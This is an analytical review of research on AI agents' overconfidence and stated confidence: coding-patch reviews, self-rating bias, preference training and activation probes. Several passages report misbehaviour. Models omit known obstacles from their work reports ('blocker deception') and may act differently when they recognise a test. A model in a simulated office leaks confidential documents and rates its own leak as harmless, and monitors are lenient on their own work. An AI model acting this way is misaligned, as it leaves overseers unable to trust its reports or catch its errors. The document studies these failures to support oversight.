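Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. But it fell about equally whether the run later succeeded or failed, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. A drop in confidence would therefore be little help to an operator deciding whether to stop a run early or call a person.

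Between the first checkpoint and the last, Claude's confidence fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed. A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped sharply would have been a little more likely to stop a successful run than a failed one. Gemini's estimates became more informative, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but only 22 of its runs succeeded, so that figure is imprecise.

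GPT's expected calibration error still fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints. Its estimates had drifted down towards a low success rate for good and bad runs alike, so anyone who tracked only calibration error would have wrongly concluded that the agent was learning from the run.

Claude's average estimate of success was also much higher for the finished patch (61%) than after three quarters of the steps (17%). Different agents made the two estimates from different material, so the gap doesn't show one agent changing its mind. Still, an operator who saw only the final estimate would not know that an earlier one had been so low.

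### Does looking for bugs help?

The bug-hunting reviewers had instructions to search for flaws, edge cases and gaps before estimating the chance that a patch worked. In one task, an agent had to make a library catalog return a missing book identifier. Its patch, which failed, added the identifier to a list of default fields. The ordinary reviewer thought this fit the existing code and estimated 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that a later function would drop the field, and estimated 25%.

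Overall, bug-hunting reduced the share of failed patches rated 0.7 or more from 72% to 45%. It raised the review cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52, which is cheap if the reviews are really better.

Estimates don't improve just by being lower. If every estimate drops by 12 points, a filter set at 0.70 passes the same patches that a filter set at 0.82 passed before. Fewer broken patches pass, but fewer working ones do too, and the operator could have had the same result without bug-hunting by raising the threshold. Bug-hunting adds information only if estimates fall further for broken patches than for working ones.

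| Model | Average fall, working patches | Average fall, broken patches | AUROC, ordinary → bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

Bug-hunting only shifted GPT's estimates uniformly. Kaddour and colleagues got far better calibration by rescaling the ordinary estimates, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. But estimates that rank patches so poorly can reach an ECE of 0.01 only if nearly all of them end up close to 35%, the overall success rate, which would make them useless for choosing which patches to read.

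For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell two to four times further for broken patches than for working ones, which suggests that the reviewers found real bugs, though neither result is statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09). A threshold of 0.7 would still have let through 45% of failures, so more than half of the accepted patches would have been broken even if every working patch had passed.

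The three models also agreed less often in bug-hunting reviews than in estimates made before the work. Before the work, they predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right, so an operator who consulted all three would have been falsely reassured. In the bug-hunting reviews, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. Part of the change may come from having a patch to read, which the models lacked when they made the earlier estimates.

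For GPT, taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work gave the best calibration, reducing the ECE from 0.42 to 0.32, but taking the higher one ranked the patches better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.57. Claude showed the same pattern. With 100 tasks, the difference in ranking could be noise.

### How far the coding results carry

One hundred tasks are enough to show that these models were badly overconfident, but the rankings remain uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC after ordinary review is 0.46 to 0.70, which includes both chance and a moderately useful signal.

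Kaddour and colleagues let the reviewing agents read and search the code but not run it, to keep them from seeing the test results. Engineers normally run a patch when they review it, and so do many commercial agents, so reviewers in actual use may do better. The study also relied on prompts alone, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained to predict failure would do better.

Newer models have replaced all three and can finish much longer software tasks. A higher success rate would shrink the overconfidence even if the estimates stayed the same, but it wouldn't by itself improve the ranking. Kaddour and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from other models. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on coding tasks before and during the attempt, and found that every model was overconfident.

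Another small test suggests that the usefulness of a model's reported confidence depends a good deal on the type of task. It covered 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks. Reported confidence was informative on the three question-answering sets (GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA) but much less so on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. The paper presents this contrast as more reliable than the exact figures, which may not hold for other models or benchmarks. Because the same two models did both kinds of work, the contrast can't be due to a difference between models. With only one software benchmark, though, it could come from the length of the tasks, their difficulty or something particular to code. The test also included an exploratory comparison of confidence with agreement among repeated answers, on only 110 decisions.

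The evidence on much longer tasks is less direct. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) removed the method from the code of five AI research papers and had an agent running GPT-5 try to beat the earlier methods that remained. The agent succeeded in only one of 15 runs, each lasting 12 to 24 hours, though in that run it also beat the published paper's method. On average it completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks.

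Garikaparthi and colleagues list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the agent's recurring failures. The agent could run the official grading script as it worked, so unlike the reviewers of the software patches, it had access to objective scores. This evidently didn't stop it from pursuing bad ideas. However, this finding describes the agent's behavior and can't be compared with the estimates in the software study.

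### Judging work in the same conversation

In the software study, a separate agent reviewed the code. It is simpler and cheaper to ask the agent that wrote the code, in the same conversation, whether the code is right, but this seems to make the judgment worse.

A model's preference for its own style can't explain its overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues checked this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini each assess both models' patches, and the estimates were too high in every combination. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, giving them 91% and its own 72%.

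*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same work differently depending on where it appears. In the baseline, the model saw a patch in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In a second format, the patch was the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply.

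When GPT-5 rated the correctness of its own patches from 0 to 10, its ratings separated correct from incorrect patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the reply after the patch, and 0.89 in the same reply as the patch. Compared with ratings in a new conversation, those in the original conversation rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. This is especially harmful for a filter that relies on the ratings, because it can let more incorrect patches through.

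The effect on safety judgments was larger in some cases. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that seemed to come from the maintainers and steered models towards insecure patches. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed the bad advice, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

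Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a patch had almost no effect on its rating. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. The bias came from where the work appeared in the conversation. More reasoning before the rating didn't consistently reduce the bias, at least in Claude Sonnet 4.

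This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. Developers often test a monitor (a model that checks an agent's actions) on stored examples, many written by other models. When Khullar and colleagues placed GPT-5's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's own replies, Claude's ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, as good as in a new conversation. A developer who saw that result might set a confidence threshold and then have the model monitor its own work, where it could miss more errors than the test suggested.

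The AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 in the other software study. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Khullar and colleagues used SWE-bench, which is older and easier than SWE-bench Pro. Its problems and fixes have been public for years, so a model may recognize the fixes from its training data. Their models also wrote each patch in a single attempt, which may have left more obvious mistakes. The 0.99 is good evidence that position matters, since everything else stayed the same, but it is poor evidence that a model in a new conversation can spot failures in unfamiliar work.

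The remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes somewhat more computation because the model has to process the material again. The rating can still be too high. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study worked separately from the agent that wrote the patch, yet they overestimated the success rate by at least 34 points in ordinary reviews and at least 20 points when they looked for bugs. An agent that rates its own work at the end of a hard task might well do worse, but Khullar and colleagues didn't test long runs with many steps.

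### Obstacles missing from the report

An agent may also run into a problem and leave it out of its report. In November 2026, OpenAI released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which documents the models' safety tests, calls this omission "blocker deception".

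The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's summary, which rates both models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This failure differs from that of Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, who mostly failed to recognize that a patch was broken. Better judgment would have helped those reviewers, but it would not help an agent that leaves out an obstacle it already knows about.

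Suppose a company asks an agent to add up twelve monthly expense files, but the file for June is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports a total for the year without mentioning the missing file. A filter for low confidence may find none, because the agent can be 98% sure of its addition, and a filter for mentions of trouble finds nothing either. A person who reads the report sees a plausible total and would have to open the folder or the run log to discover that June is missing.

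When an agent fails to mention an obstacle, the effect is the same as if it had reported high confidence, because the filter has no reason to escalate the run. If 100 runs hit an obstacle that spoils the result and the agent mentions it in 70 of them, a rule that escalates every reported obstacle misses the other 30, an escape rate of 30%. Omissions are harder to correct than overconfident scores, because rescaling can't recover an obstacle that the agent never mentioned.

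OpenAI reports that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This is encouraging because instructions are quick and easy to change. But customers who run the same models in their own software may have to write similar instructions and test whether they work.

The tests might also understate the problem. According to the system card's summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If a model reports obstacles more faithfully when it recognizes a test, it will omit more of them in ordinary work, where there may be no other record to check its report against.

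## Does training on human preferences inflate stated confidence?

Nearly all the models discussed so far had further training after the base model, usually including RLHF or a similar method. Researchers often blame this preference training for overconfidence, but they tend to merge two claims. The first is that preference training distorts token probabilities, so that a model puts 99% on answers that are right 80% of the time. The second is that it raises verbalized confidence, so that the model writes "95%" more often. Either could be true without the other, because training can change the stated number without changing the probabilities behind the answer. The first claim has much better support than the second.

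### Token probabilities before and after

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, the probabilities the largest models gave each letter matched their accuracy well across a wide range of tests. In a quick extra experiment, versions trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests.

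To apply a temperature *T*, software raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives two options 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 86% and 14%. If RLHF distorted probabilities only by making the reverse change, an operator could correct them with a single temperature. Kadavath and colleagues warned, though, that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways no temperature can correct.

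OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains a similar finding. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) summarize it in *Just Ask for Calibration* as showing that RLHF can worsen the calibration of a model's probabilities. They saw the same thing when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B.

The likely reason is that the two kinds of training reward different things. Suppose answer A follows a question 70% of the time in the training text and answer B 30% of the time. A base model's expected loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 70%. Now suppose raters prefer A 70% of the time and training gives one point for the preferred answer. A model that answers A with probability *q* scores 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q* on average, which is highest when *q* is 1. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits this pressure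 but doesn't remove it.

Statisticians call a loss "proper" if honest probabilities minimize it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts from this that base models should be well calibrated and that later training can break their calibration. It tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies), and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The first two, both trained with proper losses, were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the prediction, but the test covered only one family of small models.

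Base models can help calibrate the models tuned from them. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a base model's confidence as a reference for a Llama 3.1 model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The tuned model's ECE on medical questions fell from 25% to 5%.

### Stated confidence before and after

Tian and colleagues' best-known result is more hopeful. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the Llama 2 chat model for an answer and the probability that it was right. The closed models didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated these by asking each question ten times and counting how often each answer came up. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the token probabilities. On trivia, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.02 for stated confidence and 0.08 for the estimated probabilities. On common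 misconceptions, the errors were 0.35 and 0.45, and asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with its own probability, reduced the 0.35 to 0.20. The exceptions were the first Claude, whose stated confidence was worse calibrated on two of the three question sets, and Llama 2, whose results were mixed.

The study compared stated confidence with token probabilities in the same RLHF-trained models. It didn't measure stated confidence before RLHF, so it doesn't show that RLHF teaches models to report their confidence well. In an invented example, RLHF raises a base model's calibration error from 0.05 to 0.20 for token probabilities and from 0.10 to 0.12 for stated confidence. Stated confidence is then the better calibrated signal, even though RLHF made both worse.

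*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* provides the missing comparison, testing base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. It also separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

| Signal | Base model | Tuned, without chat format | Tuned, with chat format |
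|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Both signals got worse, mostly because of the tuning. To give stated percentages, the models rated all four options of each question in turn, including ones they would never have chosen. Only one option in four is right, so errors as large as 0.55 must come mainly from overconfidence. But tuning can't be the only cause of that overconfidence, because the base models' stated percentages were already badly overconfident, with an error of 0.39.

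*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when comparing base and tuned versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test. The tuned versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC for token probability, stated numbers and hedging words such as "probably". The improvement held across model sizes.

Both studies included Qwen3, so the choice of models alone can't explain why their results conflict. Tao and colleagues let the models reason briefly and then rate only the answer they had given, which is much closer to how an operator would use stated confidence. They also excluded replies in the wrong format. Base models may be bad at following such a prompt, in which case tuning would improve their stated confidence by teaching them to do the task. Neither study separated preference training from the other stages of tuning,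 so we can't determine the effect of preference training from either one.

### Reward models prefer the higher number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first compared two pairs of open models, each with one version from before preference training and one from after. The later version was trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, in one pair and with DPO in the other. The models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The earlier versions spread their ratings over much of the scale, while the later ones mostly gave ratings near the top.

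To find out why, the researchers examined reward models, the models of human preferences that score replies during RLHF. They used pairs of replies from RewardBench, which labels the better reply "chosen" and the other "rejected". They made two copies of the same reply and added a line with a confidence score to each, using a random whole number from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the reply was a rejected one. In another test, the researchers gave the chosen reply a low confidence score and the rejected reply a high one. The reward models then preferred the rejected reply far more often than they did without the confidence scores.

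This is good evidence of a bias, because the researchers changed only the stated confidence. A model trained on such a reward could get a higher reward by writing "10" regardless of its answer.

Ordinary preference training rarely tests this, though, because few of its prompts ask for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues therefore trained one model with plain PPO. They trained another with the same reward model, but added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The first three rows of the table below compare both models with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they started from. All figures are averages over six question sets that the models answered without reasoning first. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a model's average stated confidence can be at most its accuracy plus ECE.

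| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51% | 0.43 | 94% | 0.55 |
| Plain PPO | 54% | 0.41 | 95% | 0.55 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 54% | 0.46 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| PPO with a calibrated reward model | 54% | 0.37 | 92% | 0.56 |
| PPO with an adjusted reward | 54% | 0.33 | 87% | 0.54 |

Plain PPO hardly changed the figures. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse, but for this model ECE fell on four of the six sets, largely because accuracy rose. With Mistral-7B, ECE rose on five of the six, though never by more than 0.02. Requests for confidence during training had a much clearer effect. On three of the sets, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 100%, which means that the model rated nearly every answer 10 out of 10. Its stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right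 answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.51). So the bias can make stated confidence useless when a model has to give it during training, but it explains much less about models that didn't have to.

### Two corrections to the reward

The last two rows of the table are corrections that Leng and colleagues propose. Neither needs an answer key.

The first retrains the reward model. An ordinary reward model learns to score the chosen reply above the rejected one. The calibrated version gets further training on both replies with high and low confidence scores attached, using the loss

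loss = −log σ(*R*(chosen, high) − *R*(chosen, low)) − log σ(*R*(rejected, low) − *R*(rejected, high)).

Here *R* is the reward model's score and σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*), which turns a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives a rejected reply 2.0 points when the reply states high confidence and 1.0 when it states low confidence. The second term is then −log σ(−1), or about 1.31. If the scores were swapped, it would be about 0.31. Training therefore pushes the reward model towards scoring chosen replies higher when they state high confidence and rejected replies higher when they state low confidence.

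The second correction leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. Software removes the confidence from the reply, gets a score *r* for the rest, and compares it with a running average *A* of recent scores. (After each batch, the new average is 0.1 times the batch's mean score plus 0.9 times the old average.) If *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1,

adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − *A*) × (*s* − 0.5).

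The table shows the adjusted reward for a poor answer and a good answer at two confidence levels, assuming a running average of 1.0.

| | Confidence 0.2 | Confidence 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor answer, score 0.4 | 0.76 | −0.20 |
| Good answer, score 1.6 | 1.24 | 2.20 |

Certainty now costs the model almost a full point on the poor answer and earns it almost a full point on the good one.

Both corrections reduced ECE, and scores on two general tests of chat quality stayed close to those of plain PPO. But AUROC barely changed, at 0.56 and 0.54 compared with 0.55 for plain PPO. A filter built on these ratings would let through fewer errors at a fixed threshold, because the model is less confident overall, but it would separate correct answers from incorrect ones hardly better than chance.

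This is partly because the adjustment to the reward is proportional to *s* − 0.5. The expected reward is therefore always highest when the model states 0 or 1, never a value like 0.7, even if the answer's expected score is only slightly above average. Some rewards that score stated confidence against the correct answer do not have this flaw. "Chosen" also means only that a reply was preferred to another, and both may be wrong.

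The same idea worked better with DPO. Leng and colleagues added the calibration terms to the DPO loss and trained a Mistral model that had already been through ordinary DPO. When the model reasoned first, its average ECE over the six sets fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data gave about half of this gain (ECE 0.24, AUROC 0.61). An AUROC of 0.66 is still a weak signal for deciding what to check.

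### Ten to 35 times as many confident errors

The largest reported effect is on token probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 short factual questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. It did not measure the confidence that models state in words, so its results don't apply to filters that use verbalized confidence.

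The table uses a threshold of 0.95. Each cell shows the base model's figure, then the tuned model's. The last three columns are computed from the published counts.

| Model | Confident errors | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 11% → 25% | 4% → 25% | 0.9% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 9% → 31% | 3% → 26% | 0.4% → 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 6% → 25% | 3% → 11% | 0.4% → 4.9% |
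| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 8% → 24% | 3% → 11% | 0.6% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 13% → 40% | 4% → 23% | 1.0% → 16.5% |

Confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of this increase came from the tuned models reaching the 0.95 threshold two to four times as often, for right answers as well as wrong ones. An operator could offset some of that with a stricter threshold. But the error rate among accepted answers at the same threshold also rose, by a factor of three to ten.

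The exact multiples are uncertain because the study's counts are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, it reports a 35-fold increase in one comparison and a 10-fold increase in another. The tuned models are also less accurate than the base models in the main results but more accurate in a breakdown by question set. Still, every version of the counts shows a large increase, and it isn't an artifact of grading. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and judged 98.6% of them plainly false.

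Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat format was responsible. When they gave three tuned models a bare question without it, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. They conclude that the changed weights explain most of the effect. The counts support this less clearly than Huang and colleagues suggest, because removing the chat format eliminated more than half of the confident errors in two of the three models (59% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Llama 3 8B) and 47% in Mistral-7B.

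### Which stage of training adds them?

The part of the study most useful for judging preference training follows one Llama 3.1 model through its published training stages. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to check whether each answer is right and doesn't involve preferences.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of all answers | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
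| Base model | 63 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 2.8% | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 852 | 3.8% | 13% |

Preference training with DPO added 363 of the 789 extra confident errors (46%), more than verifiable rewards (29%) or supervised fine-tuning (25%). Answers stayed about three words long throughout, so length doesn't explain the increase.

Results for a second model family, based on Mistral-7B, are harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop occurred because the model had begun to answer in full sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average probability. The probabilities for the first word of the answer became more concentrated at both stages.

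### Errors that repeat

When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the tuned models kept giving the same wrong name in 68.4% of cases. Filters based on agreement between answers therefore also worked less well for these models. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones.

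Other attempts to catch the errors at the time of use also did poorly. Among those that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, the best removed only 8.3% of the confident errors. Prompting the model to express doubt removed 5.6% but also lost about a third of the correct answers.

To see where the overconfidence arises, the researchers decoded the word that each layer of the model would have predicted. No answer was clearly favored until the last 15% of the layers, where one quickly became dominant. This pattern was the same for confident right answers and confident wrong ones, so the intermediate predictions gave no early warning of errors. That doesn't rule out detecting errors from other internal signals, such as the final-layer activations on which Alves and Vermeersch trained a classifier.

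### Capping the margin

For each pair of replies, direct preference optimization (DPO) computes a margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(margin), which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, training can always lower it further by making the model surer, even about facts it doesn't know.

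Huang and colleagues replace the margin with the smaller of the margin and a cap. Once the margin reaches the cap, a further increase brings no gain. The cap depends on how unsure the starting model was:

cap = 3.8 × e^(−*H* ÷ log *V*),

where *H* is the entropy of the starting model's predictions and *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The cap is 3.8 if the starting model was certain and about 1.4 if it had no idea.

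In tests on Mistral-7B, the cap made little difference after one pass through the training data, with 1,591 confident errors compared with 1,630 for ordinary DPO. After eight passes, the capped model made 1,559 confident errors and the ordinary model made 2,409, a 35% reduction, and accuracy was 47.6% with the cap and 43.8% without it. Most of that advantage arose because the extra passes made the ordinary model worse, so the cap mainly protects against overtraining. Even the best result, 1,480 confident errors, is about 15 times the base model's 97.

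### Higher confidence in its own answers

The chat format affects stated confidence in another way. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* asked models how likely an answer was to be right, placing the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. On MMLU, placing the same answer in the assistant's turn rather than the user's raised stated confidence by an average of 18 percentage points when models gave a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". The study calls this ownership bias and also found it in GPT-5.2, where the increases were 11 and 22 points.

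The size of the bias varied a lot by model and by type of problem. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters but less than 2 points in the largest Llama. The same Qwen3 model showed almost no bias on math problems.

The bias is in the opposite direction from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. In the main test, however, the researchers inserted every option in turn, so most of the answers were ones the model would not have chosen. The wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer".

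The remedy is to present the model's answer as part of the user's message when asking for confidence. This needs no retraining and reduced ECE on MMLU by an average of 0.18 for stated percentages. Moving the work into a new conversation is a similar remedy for agents that review their own patches. It is less clear how much the change helps a filter, because confidence fell for right and wrong answers alike and the study doesn't report AUROC. The effect may be little different from raising the threshold, as with GPT's bug-hunting reviews.

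The study also didn't use this test to compare models before and after preference training. Ownership bias demonstrably inflates confidence, but nobody has shown that preference training causes the bias.

### Training a model to agree

People tend to like replies that agree with them, so preference training might cause overconfidence by teaching sycophancy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to be more sycophantic. The training prompts contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could also earn a bonus of up to 0.5 for using words that express certainty. A control model had ordinary fine-tuning on correct trivia answers.

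Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic model. The sycophantic model's ECE did not differ significantly from the original's (*p* = 0.38) or the control's (*p* = 0.41). After a standard rescaling of all three models' probabilities, the sycophantic model was better calibrated than the original, with an ECE of 0.042 compared with 0.060.

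This null result is weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless. Training was short, and in a small check beforehand the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three cases, so the reward may not have changed it much. Sahoo also rewarded confident language but measured the probabilities of the answer options. If training had made the model sound surer without changing those probabilities, the test would have missed it.

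### When guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue instead that models guess confidently because most tests, and the training aimed at doing well on them, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

Suppose two models can correctly answer 700 of 1,000 questions. Model A answers "I don't know" to the other 300 and scores 700. Model B guesses, gets 60 of them right and scores 760. Model B ranks higher on the leaderboard, although it gave 240 wrong answers and Model A gave none. If each wrong answer lost three points instead, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%, and Model B would score 40. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize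 wrong answers more than "I don't know", because a few extra tests for false claims can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that many errors arise before any preference training. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, its theory predicts that a base model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. Later training could then leave the errors in place while removing the doubt the model expresses. The paper also notes that preference training has reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

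Kalai and colleagues' argument convincingly explains why models so seldom say "I don't know", but it explains stated percentages less well. A test that grades only the answer gives the same score whether the model writes "95%" or "60%", so the model has no reason to be honest about the number and no direct reason to inflate it. Kalai and colleagues offer theory and examples, but no experiment that changes the scoring and then measures the model's confidence. The closest evidence is the last training stage of the Llama 3.1 model in Huang and colleagues' study, where rewards for right answers were followed by 37% more confident errors.

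### Which causes do experiments support?

Reward-model bias has the best experimental support as a cause of inflated stated confidence, since Leng and colleagues changed only the confidence number in a reply and then showed that training on the biased reward raises stated confidence. Its effect in current products depends on how often developers ask models for confidence during training, which they rarely disclose. For token probabilities, the stage-by-stage comparisons show that DPO makes confident errors more common, but so do stages that involve no preferences. The claim that "RLHF makes models overconfident" is therefore too narrow for token probabilities and, given Tao and colleagues' results, still unproven as a general rule for stated confidence.

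Researchers could settle much of this by training copies of one model on the same prompts, varying whether training includes preference rewards and whether it penalizes wrong guesses, and recording both kinds of confidence after each stage. Nearly all the training experiments so far used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, but a leading developer could run this one on a much larger model.

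Further training can triple the share of a model's answers that pass a fixed confidence threshold while making the accepted answers less reliable. A customer's threshold may therefore become much looser when a provider updates the model, even though nobody has changed the setting. Operators can detect this only by grading a new set of answers, which they can do before it is settled whether preference training inflates stated confidence.

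## Can a more reliable signal be read out or trained?

A better filter needs information about which answers are wrong. Researchers have looked for this information in models' activations and have tried to train models to state it. Both approaches work to some extent, but most of the reported gains are in calibration, with less improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Doubt in the activations

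A linear probe, such as Alves and Vermeersch's classifier, is about the simplest way to read information from a model. At a given layer and token, the model has computed several thousand activations, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The probe multiplies each by a weight and adds them up:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*.

To train a probe, researchers run the model on questions, grade its answers, and choose the probe's weights to best predict from the model's activations whether each answer is right. They then test the probe on new questions. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe's score measures how far a set of activations lies along that direction.

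Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted probes to models with seven or eight billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They sampled 50 answers to each question and had the probe predict the share that were right, using only activations from before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt never mentioned confidence.

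A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the first probe's, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the two signals are about as unrelated as chance would make them.

Miao and Ungar's conclusion that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit" goes a little beyond the evidence. The probe was trained on graded answers to predict how often a model gets a question right, so it may mostly recognize hard questions. Recognizing hard questions is useful for filtering, but it isn't the same as detecting that a particular answer is wrong.

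They then used the probe to correct stated confidence through steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. The vector was the average difference between activations when the model stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence. For each question, the probe set a target and steering moved the stated number towards it. On math problems, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. These figures average 50 confidence statements per question, so a single statement would be noisier. An operator with the probe could also skip steering and apply a threshold directly to the probe's score. Steering is mainly useful when a person will read the stated number.

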